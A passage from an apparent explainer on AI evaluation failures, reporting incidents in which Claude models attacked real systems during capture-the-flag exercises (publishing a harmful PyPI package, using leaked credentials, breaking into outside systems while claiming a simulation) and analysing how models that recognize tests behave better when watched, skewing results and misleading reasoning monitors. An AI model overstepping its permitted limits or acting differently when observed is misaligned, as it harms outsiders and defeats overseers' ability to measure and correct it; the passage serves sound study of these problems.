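A model could score low without respecting the limits of the exercise. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might try if an attack were easier.

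### Four earlier incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents besides the UK AISI case, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it enabled. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

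The models went wrong in different ways:

- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public collection that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped once it realized its mistake, but in most reruns it continued.
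- Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach it and because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, and found no other cases as severe. But only a model that reached the open internet could have caused such an incident, so the search is weak evidence of how often a model would attack if given the chance. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

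Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated, but it later withdrew that judgment. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system when they saw the tool outputs one at a time, without the rest of the task. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but interpreted it differently when concluding that the system was real would have required it to stop.

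### A wrong goal, a faulty reward or something else

Neither investigation concludes that the models had learned a proxy goal. Anthropic identifies two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness, and reports no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalized better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They acknowledge that they don't know enough about its training to confirm this.

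The notation for goal misgeneralization still fits these incidents. Let R be "retrieve the flag without harming outsiders" and R′ be "retrieve the flag". In an isolated exercise there are no outsiders to harm, so the two goals earn the same reward, much as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun. On the open internet, a model can retrieve the flag while harming outsiders, which achieves R′ but not R. If the developers' reward was R, the models misgeneralized, but if it was R′, because nothing in training penalized harm to outsiders, the reward was faulty. The public evidence doesn't show which description is right, and the same was true of InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting.

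Anthropic looked for the cause in its training and found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it. This does not establish whether the rewards encouraged recklessness. Anthropic also found that adding more environments for alignment training made biased reasoning less common.

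A shortcut may have contributed to Opus 4.7's attack. In most such exercises, every machine an agent can reach belongs to the exercise, so "reachable" and "allowed" almost always coincide. Reachability was one of Opus 4.7's stated reasons for attacking. But it attacked much less often when the researchers reran parts of the transcript with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, so reachability was not all that mattered. Mythos 5 responded far less to such evidence and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Training models on exercises in which some reachable machines are off limits would directly test the shortcut explanation.

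No shortcut benchmark appears to have predicted any of these incidents, although other tests had given a partial warning. Anthropic had described milder versions of the same behaviour in earlier system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Claude Fable 5, for example, had found justifications for fixing prices in a simulated business, a practice it had previously called unethical. But the company's tests before release did not show how severe the problem was. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave the model mixed signals about whether the situation was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

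Anthropic was investigating its own products and UK AISI was investigating its own test, so both had some stake in how the incidents were explained. They reached similar conclusions, though they shared findings as they worked. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents and is also receiving transcripts of the one at UK AISI.

### When the test itself is the cue

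Waterbirds can expose a shortcut because nothing in a test photograph, such as one of a duck in a forest, indicates a test, and the classifier processes it like any other photograph. But a language agent reads instructions, file names and tool responses, and can often infer from them that it is being tested. Its behavior can then depend on that inference, just as a classifier's answer can depend on the background of a photograph.

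Suppose a model behaves badly in a share m of the situations that it takes to be real, and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes a share q of the tests, the rate that researchers measure is

(1 − q) · m

If the true rate of bad behaviour is m = 60% and the model recognizes q = 90% of tests, the tests would show bad behaviour in 6% of runs, a tenth of the true rate. If the model recognized every test, they would show none. The rules "behave well" and "behave well when tested" would then score identically, so the evaluation itself would contain a complete spurious correlation.

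This affects how to read the results of the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of its runs that it might be in a test of alignment. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less often, raised the possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. By a rough estimate from the formula, Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognize about 99.5% of the tests to score 0.3% if it were as prone to attack as Mythos 5 whenever it failed to recognize one. Recognition would have to be almost perfect to explain the whole change, but it could easily explain part of it. It is also hard to measure, since a model may recognize a test without writing that it does.

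Recognizing that a setting is artificial can also raise the measured rate of misbehavior. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual, but one that only believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, because it expects its actions to harm nobody. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, which was true. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

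The real incidents show the danger of the second kind of belief. Mythos 5 attacked real people while writing that they were simulated. A rule such as "anything goes in a simulation" is harmless in a sealed exercise, but it can cause damage when the model mistakes the real world for a simulation. The belief can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, but they missed the PyPI incident because they treated the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning.

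Researchers usually deal with a shortcut in a test set by breaking the correlation, as Sagawa and colleagues did by putting half the birds of each class on each background. They can't do this when the cue is being tested, because every test case has that cue. They can instead make tests look more like ordinary work or change how closely the model seems to be observed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Researchers can also examine records of real use, but serious failures are rare there and may already have harmed someone.

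The experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues suggests how training could make the problem worse. If its label "A" stood for situations that look like training and "B" for situations that look like real use, reinforcement learning on A could raise every score the developers see while performance on B collapsed. The researchers had this possibility in mind, and point out that it doesn't require the model to plan or intend anything. It is unknown whether ordinary training ever produces such a split, and a high score on tests that the model recognizes as tests can't rule it out.
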